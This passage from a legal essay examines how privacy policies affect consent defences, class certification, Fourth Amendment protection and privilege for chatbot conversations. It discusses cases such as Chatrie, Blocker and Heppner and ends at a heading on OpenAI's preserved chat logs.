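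Facebook's users relied on a help page to show what they expected, and OpenAI can argue that a company may likewise rely on one to show what it disclosed. That seems fair, and the page covers the practice fairly closely. But the users' best evidence is the post in which OpenAI called their conversations private. A judge who considered all the evidence together could reasonably leave the matter to a jury. A wiretap claim looks weaker, since contractors who only score answers for OpenAI may have no right to use the chats for themselves.

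### Whether an unread document can count

Companies argue that no service could operate if unread disclosures did not count. A company with hundreds of millions of users cannot find out what each of them understood. If a clear disclosure gave it no protection because people had not read it, it would have no practical way to get permission for anything, and careful companies would be no safer than deceptive ones. The business-oriented Washington Legal Foundation supported Google in the Chrome case and warned that liability for practices to which users had knowingly consented would have disastrous consequences (*Calhoun v. Google*, 2024). California's wiretap statute allows damages of $5,000 per violation, so one violation for each of a million users would come to $5 billion.

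The opposing view is that agreeing to a document nobody reads isn't real consent. According to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Signals That a Reasonable User Cannot Consent to Data Collection*, the group made this argument to the court, and one judge compared reading complicated online terms to reading hieroglyphics. Ari Waldman, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, told Bloomberg Government that an average user's behavior is very different from their ability to understand a policy. In the sign-up experiments described earlier, most people skipped the policy or spent about a minute on it, which supports his point.

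But the argument that people don't consent to a document they haven't read would also weaken cases that users have won. Few Chrome users are likely to have read the Chrome Privacy Notice, and few Facebook users the Help Center page about plug-ins, so it is hard to see how they formed an expectation from those documents. Plaintiffs can answer that a promise is different because the company wrote it and knew whether it was true. The Rodriguez plaintiffs mostly avoided the difficulty because they had all switched the setting off, so their expectation came from a choice that Google had offered them.

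The reasonable-user standard is a compromise. It assumes a user who reads the documents but is not a lawyer. This favors companies, because real users don't read the documents, but it also counts contradictory drafting against companies. The standard may even be stricter on companies than real readers are, since an experiment by Strahilevitz and Kugler found that people took vague and explicit text alike as permission. The Rodriguez jurors seem to have gone further and imagined a user who skims.

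Companies can fairly complain that the standard is hard to predict, since Judge Gonzalez Rogers and the Ninth Circuit considered the same Google documents and reached opposite results. But the uncertainty is mostly a problem for companies that leave a doubtful sentence in place, and Google's employees had identified theirs years before the trial. Google later corrected it with a one-line change, which suggests that being clear would not have been difficult, though it might have led users to ask why the switch existed.

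### Showing harm

Even if a user defeats the consent defence, a federal court will hear the case only if the user has suffered a concrete injury, a requirement known as standing. Judge Thomas made this requirement easier to meet in 2020, when he held that an invasion of privacy could be enough, and that Californians also have a stake in profits a company unjustly makes from their data, even if they lost no money. The plaintiffs had cited a study that valued a person's browsing history at $52 a year. A commentator on Goldman's law blog predicted that the ruling would make standing much easier to establish in suits against platforms.

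The Ninth Circuit has since been less receptive in some cases. In August 2025 it held that a woman could not sue Microsoft over software that recorded how she used a pet shop's website, because she had not shown the kind of harm that courts have traditionally recognised. Google cited a ruling for Microsoft when it asked Judge Seeborg to set the Rodriguez verdict aside, arguing that collecting de-identified data cannot be highly offensive, according to Shopifreaks' *Google loses a second bid to overturn the $425 million privacy verdict* (2026), but he refused. The argument will matter for AI companies, which usually remove account details before people review chats. It is weaker for chats than for clicks, since a conversation about a tremor and a difficult supervisor is private even without a name attached.

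Plaintiffs can also struggle to give enough detail, because users cannot see what happens inside a company's systems. People who used Gmail, Google Chat and Google Meet accused Google of secretly tracking their communications through its Gemini assistant. In July 2026 a judge dismissed the case but allowed them to file an amended complaint. Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now* explains that the plaintiffs gave too few specifics about the data Google accessed or the harm they might face in future. The Facebook plaintiffs could examine the requests their own browsers sent, but someone who suspects that an assistant has processed their email has much less to examine, unless an employee leaks documents, as happened with Project Lily.

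The harm is also hard to value. After the verdict, the Rodriguez plaintiffs asked Judge Seeborg to order Google to give up $2.36 billion in profits. He refused, partly because their expert had counted advertising revenue that Google might have earned anyway. To isolate the effect of the data, the plaintiffs would have had to compare what advertisers spent with what they would have spent without the data. Plaintiffs suing over AI training would find this calculation harder, because a model learns from an enormous number of conversations, each of which contributes very little.

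### Suing as a class

Most of these cases depend on a class action because only about $4 is at stake for each person. A judge allows a class action for damages only if the members' shared issues outweigh their individual ones. Consent is often the deciding issue, unless an arbitration clause or class action waiver has already ruled one out.

The Chrome users won their appeal in 2024 but failed on this point in June 2025. In *Calhoun v. Google LLC* (2025), Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California distinguished what a reasonable user would understand from implied consent, which depends on what a particular person knew. Google had shown that users could have learned about the collection from its privacy policy, account agreements, help pages and notices on other websites. Google had recorded more than 225 million views of the policy in a little over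 two years, and 89% of the accounts that saw its 2016 banner had accepted it. She concluded that the court would have to ask what each user had understood, because millions of people had been exposed to different combinations of these disclosures.

Judge Seeborg, in the same court, took the opposite view in Rodriguez. He saw a contradiction in Google arguing both that its disclosures were unambiguous and that users had understood them differently. After the trial Google again challenged the class, pointing out that the lead plaintiff, Anibal Rodriguez, had been troubled by data from a sleep apnoea app but had called data from the Target shopping app "not a big deal". The judge kept the class together because all its members shared the same main complaint, that Google had collected data after telling users it would not.

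Some of the difference comes from how the lawyers defined the classes. Everyone in Rodriguez had turned off the same control, whereas the proposed Chrome class covered people who had not turned a feature on. A class of ChatGPT users who had switched off training would resemble the Rodriguez class. A class of everyone whose chats a contractor might have read would be more like the Chrome class, because some of them will have seen OpenAI's help page or news reports about the programme.

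Unfortunately, under the Chrome decision, a company that scatters its disclosures across many documents will find it harder to prove that a reasonable user consented, but easier to argue that each user learned something different and that the court should not certify a class. For a company worried mainly about class actions, one prominent notice that turns out to be wrong may be riskier than a dozen obscure pages.

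A case can continue after plaintiffs lose class status. The Chrome plaintiffs pursued individual claims, and in June 2026 Google largely failed to get several of them dismissed, according to Law360's *Google Can't Ditch Most Chrome Privacy Claims*. But far less money is at stake in individual claims.

Users who get a class certified may still receive no money. Google settled a lawsuit over Chrome's Incognito mode by agreeing to delete data and change its policies, without paying damages to the class. In August 2026 a divided Ninth Circuit panel approved a settlement over location data in which Google pays $62 million to the plaintiffs' lawyers and outside organisations. Individual users get nothing because, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Google Privacy Deal With No Class Payouts*, the judges agreed that paying all of them was not feasible.

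## Does a privacy policy weaken protection against the government?

American appeals courts disagree about whether a privacy policy weakens users' protection against the government. Three have held that a company's reserved right to look at users' files does not give the police the same right, while two have enforced such terms against defendants. The government argues that users who agreed to let a company read or share their data had no privacy left for the police to invade. Companies use a similar consent defence against private lawsuits.

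The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. Police looking for evidence of a crime generally need a warrant from a judge, who must find a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence. The amendment restrains only the government, so a company that reads its users' chats does not violate it.

### From the phone booth to the phone

The reasonable expectation test comes from *Katz v. United States* (1967). Courts had previously mostly asked whether officers trespassed on private property. In *Katz*, federal agents had attached a listening device to a telephone booth and recorded a man's side of his calls. The Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment "protects people, not places". Justice John Harlan wrote a separate opinion with the two-part test that courts still use, under which a person must have expected privacy and society must consider that expectation reasonable.

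The third-party doctrine limits this protection. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his cheques and deposit slips, because he had voluntarily given the information to the bank and taken the risk that it would tell the government. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to the numbers a person dials. If courts applied the doctrine strictly to chatbots, police would never need a warrant to get users' messages, since they all go to a company.

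The Supreme Court refused to apply the third-party doctrine strictly in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a string of robberies had ordered a phone company, without a warrant, to hand over seven days of records showing which cell towers a suspect's phone had used. The Court held that this was a search because the records were far more revealing than cheques or phone numbers and people do not really "share" them. A phone creates them automatically, and modern life is hard to manage without one. The Court called its decision narrow and left *Miller* and *Smith* in place.

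### What Google told users about Location History

In *Chatrie v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided on June 29, 2026, the user had turned on Google's Location History rather than merely carrying a phone. The feature recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 metres, and could estimate which floor of a building the phone was on. More than 500 million people had enabled it.

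After a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, in 2019, police obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify phones that were near a place at a particular time. Google first supplied anonymous data on 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union. Police looked more closely at nine of them and then got the names of three, including Okello Chatrie, whose phone had arrived about ten minutes before the robbery.

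The government argued that Chatrie had volunteered his location because Location History was an "optional add-on" that only about a third of Google's account holders used. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Court, noted that Google asked users to turn it on when they created an account and again when they set up apps such as Maps or Photos. Google also warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without the feature. Once on, the feature ran constantly, even if the user deleted the app that had prompted them to enable it.

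Google's prompt left out how often Google would record a user's location, how precise the records would be, and how it might pass them to the government. Kagan doubted that people who accepted the prompt were "sharing" a full catalogue of their movements in the normal sense. Justice Samuel Alito noted in dissent that Google told users elsewhere that it might share location information with law enforcement. The majority evidently gave more weight to the screen where people made the choice, much as the Ninth Circuit did when Google's general privacy policy conflicted with its Chrome notice.

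Kagan's broader answer, which matters more for other products, was that almost everything people do on a smartphone requires some kind of opt-in, including sending an email, uploading a photo and adding a calendar entry. If each opt-in removed constitutional protection, very little on a phone would be protected. She also did not want protection to depend on a feature's popularity. The government had suggested that the case would be "much closer" if 80% of active account holders used Location History, and she asked what would happen if a popular feature became less popular.

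She compared Location History with emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which users reasonably regard as their own even though Google stores them. People could edit their location records and used them to remember a restaurant or a walk, as they would a personal journal. The Court therefore held that obtaining even two hours of this data was a search. It left the lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

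### The vote and the dissents

The vote was six to three. Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Sonia Sotomayor, Brett Kavanaugh and Ketanji Brown Jackson joined Kagan's opinion. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but would abandon both the *Katz* test and the third-party doctrine, and ask instead whether the data belonged to the user.

Gorsuch based his answer on Google's documents. Google had described Location History as the user's information, let users review, edit, export and delete it, and promised to protect it from unauthorised access. In his view, those rights made it Chatrie's property, although Google could use it for some purposes. Google (2026) had argued in a brief to the Court that its terms and privacy policy protect users from unlawful government intrusion. So a privacy policy can strengthen a user's position against the police.

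Alito thought *Miller* should have decided the case because Google did more than store Chatrie's data for him. In his view, Google used the data to target advertising, as the bank in *Miller* had used its records for its own business, and Chatrie took the risk of disclosure in return for the service. Alito added that *Carpenter* concerned at least a week of records that nobody could avoid creating, whereas most account holders did not use Location History. Justice Clarence Thomas joined only the part of Alito's opinion arguing that the Court should not have taken the case. Justice Amy Coney Barrett accepted *Carpenter* and had no objection to hearing the case, but agreed with Alito that the Fourth Amendment did not protect information about Chatrie's trips in public that he had chosen to give Google.

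Alito's best objection is that the majority did not explain where the exception ends. Card payments can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist as clearly as a phone's location can, yet *Miller* still leaves bank records unprotected. He asked whether police now need a warrant for someone's Amazon purchases or Google searches, which he thinks the third-party doctrine clearly covers, and Kagan did not answer. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* calls the ruling narrow and incremental and finds Alito's warnings of upheaval overblown, but agrees that the Court has not fully explained why bank records and location records differ.

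### When the terms let the company look

*Chatrie* was about whether using a service exposes a person's data, while another group of cases is about whether the small print does. The leading decision in users' favour is *United States v. Warshak* (2010), from the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for four states including Ohio. In a fraud investigation, the government had obtained about 27,000 of a man's emails from his internet provider, NuVox, without a warrant. NuVox had told subscribers that it "may access and use" their information to run and protect the service.

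The judges held that this did not remove his expectation of privacy. Telephone companies could listen to calls when the Supreme Court decided *Katz*, but the caller still won. A hotel guest knows that a cleaner has a key, but this does not entitle the police to search the room.

The Second Circuit's *United States v. Maher* (2024) and the Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Nico Aaron Lowers* (2026) applied similar reasoning to Google. Both cases began when Google's software matched a user's files to known images of child sexual abuse. The software compares hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents, so nobody at Google has to open the file. In *Lowers*, Judge Thacker wrote that Google had found 156 matches in one account and that a reviewer had opened only 31 of them. A police detective later opened at least three of the others without a warrant.

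The trial judge in that case thought Google's warning that it might analyse content for illegal material had defeated the user's expectation of privacy. Thacker accepted that the warning reduced that expectation, but wrote that a user who knows Google may occasionally look through his files does not therefore expect the government to have the same access.

The Eleventh Circuit had taken the opposite view of parcels in *United States v. Young* (2003). The defendants had sent cash by Federal Express in packages whose labels prohibited cash and warned that the company might open them. Federal Express gave the packages to tax investigators who asked for them. The judges thought no reasonable person could expect privacy after signing such a label. They also held that the company could consent to the search on the senders' behalf, according to *Can an ISP's Terms of Service Defeat Fourth Amendment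 Protections?* (Anello and Albert, 2026), an article by two defence lawyers. Thacker found this reasoning unpersuasive.

In May 2026, the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, sided with *Young*. Judge Easterbrook (2026), in *United States v. Adam Blocker*, treated the question as one of consent. Dropbox, a file storage company, had found child abuse images in Blocker's files and reported them. Its terms allowed it to check files for illegal use and to disclose information for five purposes, including preventing abuse of its service, so Blocker had given it permission to look and to report what it found. Easterbrook acknowledged that few people study consumer contracts, but said this was no reason to read one with "a thumb on the scale".

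| Case | What the company reserved | Did the terms defeat the user's claim? | Why the evidence stayed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Young* (11th Circuit, 2003) | FedEx "may" open packages | Yes | No privacy left to invade |
| *Warshak* (6th Circuit, 2010) | NuVox "may" access subscriber information | No | Officers acted in good faith |
| *Maher* (2nd Circuit, 2024) | Google "may" review content | No | Officers acted in good faith |
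| *Lowers* (4th Circuit, March 2026) | Google "may" analyse content | No | Too remote from the illegal search |
| *Blocker* (7th Circuit, May 2026) | Dropbox "may" examine and disclose files | Yes | The user had consented |

Blocker's lawyers obtained an extension until October 2, 2026 to ask for Supreme Court review, according to the Supreme Court's docket for *Adam Blocker, Applicant v. United States* (2026). Easterbrook wrote his opinion while *Chatrie* was pending and thought the justices might eventually have to settle the conflict. *Chatrie* did not settle it, because Kagan addressed the opt-in and the third-party doctrine but did not decide whether terms of service can amount to consent to a search.

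### "May" and "will"

Judges who side with users often emphasise the word "may". In *Maher*, the Second Circuit noted that Google reserved the right to review content but told users not to assume that it did. The court thought users could hardly conclude from such qualified wording that they had no privacy even against the government. In the *Warshak* litigation, the Sixth Circuit suggested that the result might differ if a company stated that it *will* "audit, inspect, and monitor" everything.

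Easterbrook saw no reason why this should matter. Someone who tells an officer "You may search my house" has consented, whether or not the officer goes in. He added that a flat statement that a company inspects every file would give better warning but might be untrue.

He has a point about the word "may", which also appeared on the Federal Express label in *Young*. But making it decisive would also have odd results. Users left guessing about human review and training by a policy that says "may" would be protected from the police, while users of a company that honestly disclosed constant scanning would lose their constitutional rights. A trial judge in New York reached a similar result in *United States v. DiTomasso* (2014), finding that AOL's clear warning about helping law enforcement amounted to consent to a search, but that the chat service Omegle's passing reference did not. If the word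 were decisive, a lawyer advising a chatbot company that cared about its users' rights would have to recommend a vaguer policy.

Thacker's reasoning depends less on the word. She distinguished an earlier Fourth Circuit case in which a CIA employee lost his claim after his office warned him that it would monitor his internet use. In that case the government itself gave the warning, whereas Google is a private company. On this view, it matters most whom the user allowed to look.

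### Why the defendants still lost

Courts can exclude evidence that police obtained illegally, but they often decline to. Exclusion is meant to deter misconduct, so courts usually admit the evidence if officers reasonably believed they were acting lawfully. Maher lost for this reason, as Warshak had.

Lowers lost because the connection between the illegal search and the evidence against him was too weak. The detective's search led to a house in Virginia, where police found nothing on the family's devices. Lowers's father mentioned that his son had moved to North Carolina. Officers there interviewed Lowers, who let them search his phone and laptop, and they found four videos. He then confessed to having more on a flash drive. The charges concerned only the material found in North Carolina, so Thacker saw little to gain from excluding it.

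Chatrie may not benefit from his victory either, since police had a warrant and could say they relied on it in good faith. Timothy Carpenter also won in the Supreme Court and then lost on good-faith grounds. These rulings mostly affect what police must do in later cases. An officer in the Fourth Circuit who opens an unviewed file without a warrant will now find it much harder to claim that the law was unclear.

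### Kerr's argument, and the case against it

The law professor Orin Kerr makes the fullest argument that terms of service should have little or no effect on Fourth Amendment rights. In *Terms of Service and Fourth Amendment Rights*, Kerr (2024) found that most courts that recently considered the question treated the terms as a contract giving up rights. He thinks this is a basic mistake because Fourth Amendment rights are rights against the government, and an agreement between private parties cannot define them.

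He asks readers to imagine two roommates who wander freely into each other's bedrooms. After starting law school, they write the arrangement down, and each waives any expectation of privacy against the other. The document does not change whether the police need a warrant. In his view, a company's terms similarly record an arrangement for sharing space.

Courts have held that breaking other contracts does not necessarily end a person's constitutional protection against searches. In *Byrd v. United States* (2018), police found heroin in a rental car driven by a man not authorised to drive it under the rental agreement. The government argued that he therefore had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the car. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the agreement was about who bears the risk if something goes wrong. Tenants who break their leases also keep their rights until the landlord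 evicts them. The Sixth Circuit observed that otherwise millions of people would lose constitutional protection by paying the rent late.

Chatbot companies ban many uses, but by analogy, someone who breaks a chatbot's usage policy would keep their Fourth Amendment rights at least until the company closed the account. A federal judge in Kansas reasoned this way about a convicted sex offender whom Facebook's rules barred from having an account. Because Facebook had not removed him, he could still challenge the search.

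The opposing argument is that people can consent to searches, including by contract. In *United States v. Adkinson* (2019), which Easterbrook followed, T-Mobile gave investigators phone location records after robberies at its stores. The customer had agreed that T-Mobile could disclose information to protect its property. On this view, it would be strange if a company could enforce an arbitration clause that nobody read but could not rely on a clear permission to report crime. Companies also have good reasons to look for abuse and report it to the police.

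That last point is true even without consent. The Fourth Amendment does not apply to a private company that searches on its own initiative, so Dropbox could have checked Blocker's files and reported him without relying on its terms, as Easterbrook suggested. The consent theory matters mainly when the government asks for the search or searches further than the company did, which is when users most need a judge involved.

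Consent theory is also difficult to reconcile with civil cases. Ifrah Law's *Conviction by Clickwrap* criticizes the analysis in *Blocker* as cursory compared with the detailed scrutiny of sign-up screens in civil litigation. Easterbrook's opinion does not describe Dropbox's sign-up screen. Grok's users, by contrast, avoided a court in Texas because the links on its sign-up page were too faint. A lower standard would be hard to justify when the user is giving up a constitutional right and faces prison.

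Kerr welcomed *Maher* on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, although he found it somewhat narrowly written. His position has gained support since his article appeared, with *Maher* and *Lowers* in favor and *Blocker* against. *Chatrie* is consistent with his position but did not adopt it.

### Do expectations just follow the rules?

A test based on expectations seems circular. If courts decide that chats are unprotected, people will learn not to expect privacy in them, which will then justify the decision. Companies could start the same process by telling users in their terms not to expect privacy. A private college in Pennsylvania told students almost exactly that about its network, and in 2021 the state's highest court held that a student had therefore given up any claim to privacy in records showing where he had connected to the campus wifi.

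Gorsuch made a related complaint about *Katz* in *Chatrie*. He said nobody knows whether it concerns the expectations people actually have or those they should have. He thought judges are badly placed to measure what people actually expect and have no authority to decide what they should expect.

Matthew Kugler and Lior Strahilevitz tested the circularity worry in *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity* (2017). They surveyed Americans before and after *Riley v. California*, a widely reported 2014 Supreme Court decision that required police to get a warrant before searching the phone of someone under arrest. Expectations of privacy in phones rose slightly just after the ruling, but only among the roughly 40% who had heard of it, and the increase was gone a year later.

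This is good evidence that a single ruling does not reshape what people expect. It is weaker evidence about slow change over many years, or about the effect of repeated news stories like those on Project Lily. Still, if a famous Supreme Court decision had so little influence, a paragraph in an unread policy probably has less. Circularity is then a smaller problem in practice than in theory, but it remains a problem if judges treat the paragraph itself as proof of what people expect, as the Pennsylvania court did.

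Kagan avoided the difficulty by relying on the amendment's history and purpose instead of surveys. That makes it harder for companies to lower the standard by rewriting their policies, but it leaves judges much discretion, which was Gorsuch's other objection.

### What this means for chatbot logs

Suppose goods go missing from Marta's warehouse, and the police want everything she has typed to her chatbot. The decisions above concerned parcels, emails, stored files and location records, so a court would have to reason by analogy. Marta would have a strong argument that the police need a warrant. Her chats resemble the emails and documents that Kagan described as a user's own, she can reread and delete them, and they reveal more about her thoughts than location records would.

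The government's best reply would be that Marta was writing to the chatbot company's own product, whereas an email provider only carries a message to somebody else. Wiretap law treats OpenAI as a party to its users' conversations, and *Miller* is about what people reveal to the other party in a transaction. This argument is weaker after *Chatrie*, where the Court refused to treat location data as shared even though Google received it directly and used it for its own business. The government could still rely on Alito's view that search histories are unprotected, but NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) concludes that the majority cast serious doubt on the third-party doctrine for digital information generally.

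The company's right to review chats or train on them should not change the result in the Second, Fourth and Sixth Circuits, but it might in the Seventh. Dropbox's terms allowed disclosure in response to an "appropriate government request", and a prosecutor in the Seventh Circuit could argue that a chatbot user who accepted similar wording consented in advance to the company handing over the chats.

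Even where Marta has full protection, it is narrower than many people would assume:

- With a valid warrant, the police can get the chats. The amendment puts a judge in the way, but it doesn't keep anything secret.
- Protection for the chats may not extend to account records. In 2005 a federal court in Connecticut held that basic subscriber information, which can identify who holds an account, was not protected.
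- Chats that a company reports on its own initiative are different. If a safety reviewer reads a conversation and sends it to the police, officers can read what the reviewer read.
- Someone using a chatbot that a government employer provides, with a warning about monitoring, would probably be in the position of the CIA employee.
- Marta's supervisor could not object to a search of her account merely because she had named him, since a defendant can rely only on his own Fourth Amendment rights.

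Appeals courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a file that software has matched to a known image but no one at the company has viewed. The Second, Fourth and Ninth Circuits require one, and the Fifth and Sixth do not. Software that flags chats for review usually has no known original to compare them with and must estimate what the text means. A flag is therefore weaker evidence of what a chat contains than a match to a known image, and the case for a warrant should be stronger.

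Police could also start with a question and look for the person who asked it. Investigators have used warrants to make Google identify everyone who searched for particular words, and the same method would work on chatbot logs. Such a request is probably a search under *Chatrie*, but that doesn't mean a judge must refuse the warrant. Jackson and Sotomayor thought the later steps of the geofence warrant left too much to the officers' discretion. The police had first asked for further data on all 19 users, and narrowed the list only because Google insisted.

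The Fourth Amendment would not help Marta against her employer's lawyers, who are private parties and would use the ordinary rules for exchanging evidence in a lawsuit. It also does not settle whether chats are confidential in other ways. The ruling in *United States v. Heppner*, a 2026 criminal case about a defendant's exchanges with an AI, depended on legal privilege.

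## Can chats be used in court despite what users expected?

Chats can usually be used in court. American courts treat a saved chatbot conversation much like an email or a diary, and a user's belief that it was private does not by itself keep it out of evidence. The main exception so far protects material that people create while preparing for a lawsuit.

### Discovery, privilege and work product

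In a civil lawsuit, each side can demand documents from the other and, with a subpoena, from outsiders such as OpenAI. The federal rules limit this process, called discovery, to material that is relevant and proportionate to the needs of the case. A judge can therefore weigh someone's privacy against the value of the evidence, but private documents are not exempt.

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Work product protection covers material prepared for litigation, such as notes on how to question a witness. A client who shows a privileged letter to an outsider usually loses the privilege, but work product normally stays protected unless the opponent obtains it or becomes likely to.

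The confidentiality required for privilege differs from a Fourth Amendment expectation of privacy. *Chatrie* and *Lowers* were about whether police needed a warrant, and a valid warrant settles that question. Privilege can keep documents from prosecutors even after a lawful search, but it is much easier to lose than Fourth Amendment protection. Police may therefore need a warrant to read a chat even if privilege would not keep it from a jury.

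### The 31 documents in Heppner

Prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. In 2025, after he received a grand jury subpoena and knew he was the target, he used Claude to write reports on the arguments he might make in his defence. His lawyers had not asked him to. FBI agents searched his home when they arrested him that November, and his lawyers then told prosecutors that about 31 of the seized documents recorded his exchanges with Claude. The lawyers claimed these documents were privileged but did not challenge the warrant.

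In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled for the prosecutors on February 10, 2026, and published his reasons a week later (Rakoff, 2026). He gave three grounds for denying attorney-client privilege. One ground was that Claude is not a lawyer, which he thought was enough to decide the matter. Another was that Heppner was not seeking legal advice from Claude, since it disclaims giving any. Rakoff found this second ground a closer question because Heppner said he was preparing to talk to his lawyers. If they had told him to use Claude, it might have counted as their agent, as an accountant hired by a lawyer can.

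Rakoff's other ground was that the chats were not confidential, which he based partly on Anthropic's privacy policy. Anthropic told users that it collected their inputs and Claude's outputs, used them for training, and might disclose personal data to third parties, including government regulators. It could disclose the data "in connection with claims" and litigation even without a subpoena. Rakoff concluded that Heppner could have had no reasonable expectation of confidentiality.

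Heppner's claim to work product protection failed because his lawyers had neither requested the documents nor contributed their thinking to them. The documents later affected the lawyers' strategy, but Rakoff held that this was not enough. He saw the doctrine as meant to protect a lawyer's mental processes, not a client's.

### Did the privacy policy matter?

The most detailed criticism comes from Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*. They agree with the result, because search results would not have been privileged either if Heppner had searched Google for defence strategies and given his lawyers a printout. But they argue that Rakoff should have stopped once he found that Claude was not a lawyer. Google Workspace and Microsoft 365 have terms similar to Anthropic's, so the rest of his reasoning could remove privilege from documents that a client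 merely drafts or stores online.

They point out that courts do not usually treat cloud storage this way. The American Bar Association lets lawyers send client information through online services if they take reasonable care. New Jersey's highest court held that an employee kept her privilege when she used personal email on a work computer, despite her employer's monitoring policy. Losing privilege would also affect some clients more than others. A client who hires a human interpreter at $50 to $150 an hour keeps the privilege, but one who uses a chatbot to translate for her lawyer might not.

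The comparison with cloud storage is imperfect because a letter to a lawyer is already privileged when the client saves it in Google Drive, whereas nearly everything in Heppner's chats began as a conversation with software. But his lawyers had also suggested that the documents contained information they had given him. That information may have been privileged before he typed it, so the fact that Claude is not a lawyer could not settle this argument. Rakoff answered that Heppner had waived any privilege by sharing the information with Claude and Anthropic, and cited the privacy policy again. He therefore needed the policy for at least this part of his ruling, and this use of it is the most worrying for ordinary clients. Someone who pastes a lawyer's email into a chatbot to have it explained could lose protection for the advice itself.

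Rakoff also treated training as a reason Heppner's chats were not confidential, without asking whether Anthropic could have trained on them. The policy he cited dates from February 2025, before Anthropic replaced its opt-in for training with an opt-out, and the opinion mentions neither. The answer would probably not have changed the result, because Anthropic separately reserved the right to disclose data, but a judge who treats training as a loss of confidentiality should find out whether the user allowed it. Rakoff did not consider whether Heppner had seen the policy either.

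The case for the ruling is that it applied old rules to a new product. A legal ethics blog post, *Client's chat with a robot is not privileged* (2026), describes the ruling as unsurprising. Courts also interpret privilege narrowly because it keeps relevant evidence from them. The National Law Review adds that the decision depended on consumer privacy terms and the absence of a lawyer's direction, and that the analysis would differ if either changed. Bloomberg Law's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that the reasoning also applies to some business services. That seems right for clients who use those services without a lawyer's direction, because a contract that forbade training on chats and disclosing them would resolve Rakoff's point about confidentiality, but Claude would still not be a lawyer.

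### Later rulings on work product

On the day Rakoff ruled from the bench, a magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make Sohyon Warner, who was suing the company Gilbarco without a lawyer, hand over records of her use of AI in the case. Patti (2026), in *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc*, found the request late, at best marginally relevant, and barred by the work product rule, which protected the chats because she had written them for the lawsuit. Using ChatGPT did not waive that protection because AI programs are "tools, not persons", and typing into one does not disclose the text to an opponent. The protection did not depend on how private the chats were, and in the same order Patti required her to authorise the release of her medical and mental-health records.

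Dominguez Braswell (2026), in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, considered Heppner directly. Archie Morgan was suing his former employer in Colorado without a lawyer. The judge gave two reasons for treating him differently from Heppner. First, the federal civil rules protect material prepared by a party, not only by a lawyer. Second, someone without a lawyer is both party and advocate, while in Heppner's case the two were separate.

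She also rejected the idea that data collection ends all privacy. Nearly all electronic communication passes through other companies, and she doubted that everyone with a Gmail account had given up confidentiality. Citing King and colleagues' study of chatbot policies, she added that chatbots invite people to reveal more than a search engine does. She still ordered Morgan to name any AI tool he had put the employer's confidential documents into, and barred him from uploading more to ordinary versions of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. By this reasoning, a user can reasonably expect some privacy in chatbot conversations even if a court considers the chatbot unsafe for someone else's confidential documents.

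*Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?*, by the law firm Baker Donelson, counts at least eight opinions in roughly four months, none from an appeals court. The table shows six of them.

| Case | Who used the AI | What the judge protected | What the other side could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Heppner* | Defendant with lawyers, acting on his own | Nothing | All the documents |
| *Warner* | Plaintiff without a lawyer | Her AI materials | None of them |
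| *Morgan* | Plaintiff without a lawyer | His preparation for the case | The name of the tool |
| *Tate Group* | A company's representative | Most of the ChatGPT conversations | The rest, and a list of evidence shared with ChatGPT |
| *Assini* | Defendant without a lawyer | Account materials held by OpenAI | None through that subpoena |
| *Conservation Law Foundation* | Expert witness | Nothing | The expert's prompts and queries |

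*Tate Group* is the ruling most favourable to users. A Texas judge read the withheld chats privately and rejected the argument that a non-lawyer who shares information with ChatGPT necessarily waives work product protection. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) notes that he expressly disagreed with *Heppner*. Experts do not have this protection, because the other side may test their methods. In December, Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reported that a district judge had required disclosure even of prompts that an expert's team used to choose which documents she reviewed.

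The courts disagree mainly about work product protection. The rulings that protected users relied on it, and none held that a conversation with an AI is itself a privileged communication with a lawyer. Rakoff's first ground has therefore held up well, but his refusal of work product protection has not. The law firm McGuireWoods called that refusal surprising in *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026).

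These decisions would do little to help Marta. She wrote to her chatbot to prepare for a meeting with her supervisor, before she was planning a lawsuit, so the message about her tremor is probably not work product. Ward (2026), in *Defending client-AI communications in California discovery*, expects defence lawyers to ask for "all communications with any artificial intelligence platform" related to a plaintiff's claims, and Marta would probably face such a request if she later sued her employer. She could object to handing over her whole history, but the relevant messages would be hard to withhold.

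### Deleted chats in the New York Times case

People can also lose control of their chats because of a lawsuit they aren't part of. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for training on their articles, and they wanted to search chat logs for passages that ChatGPT had reproduced. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, ordered OpenAI to preserve logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI asked her to reconsider, citing users' privacy, and she refused. In June the district judge, Sidney Stein, kept the order in force, according to Law360's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20M User Logs, Judge Orders* (2025).

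Users had no part in the decision. Law360 reports that Jason Bramble, the president of Spark Innovations, asked to join the case only to oppose preservation. Wang had to weigh the wishes of people who weren't parties to the case against the risk of permanently losing evidence, and she noted that OpenAI had not told her whether it had taken any steps to preserve data, or even whether it could. The duty to keep new chats ended that September. Until then, OpenAI had to keep even conversations that users had deleted, beyond its usual 30-day limit.

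### Twenty million conversations

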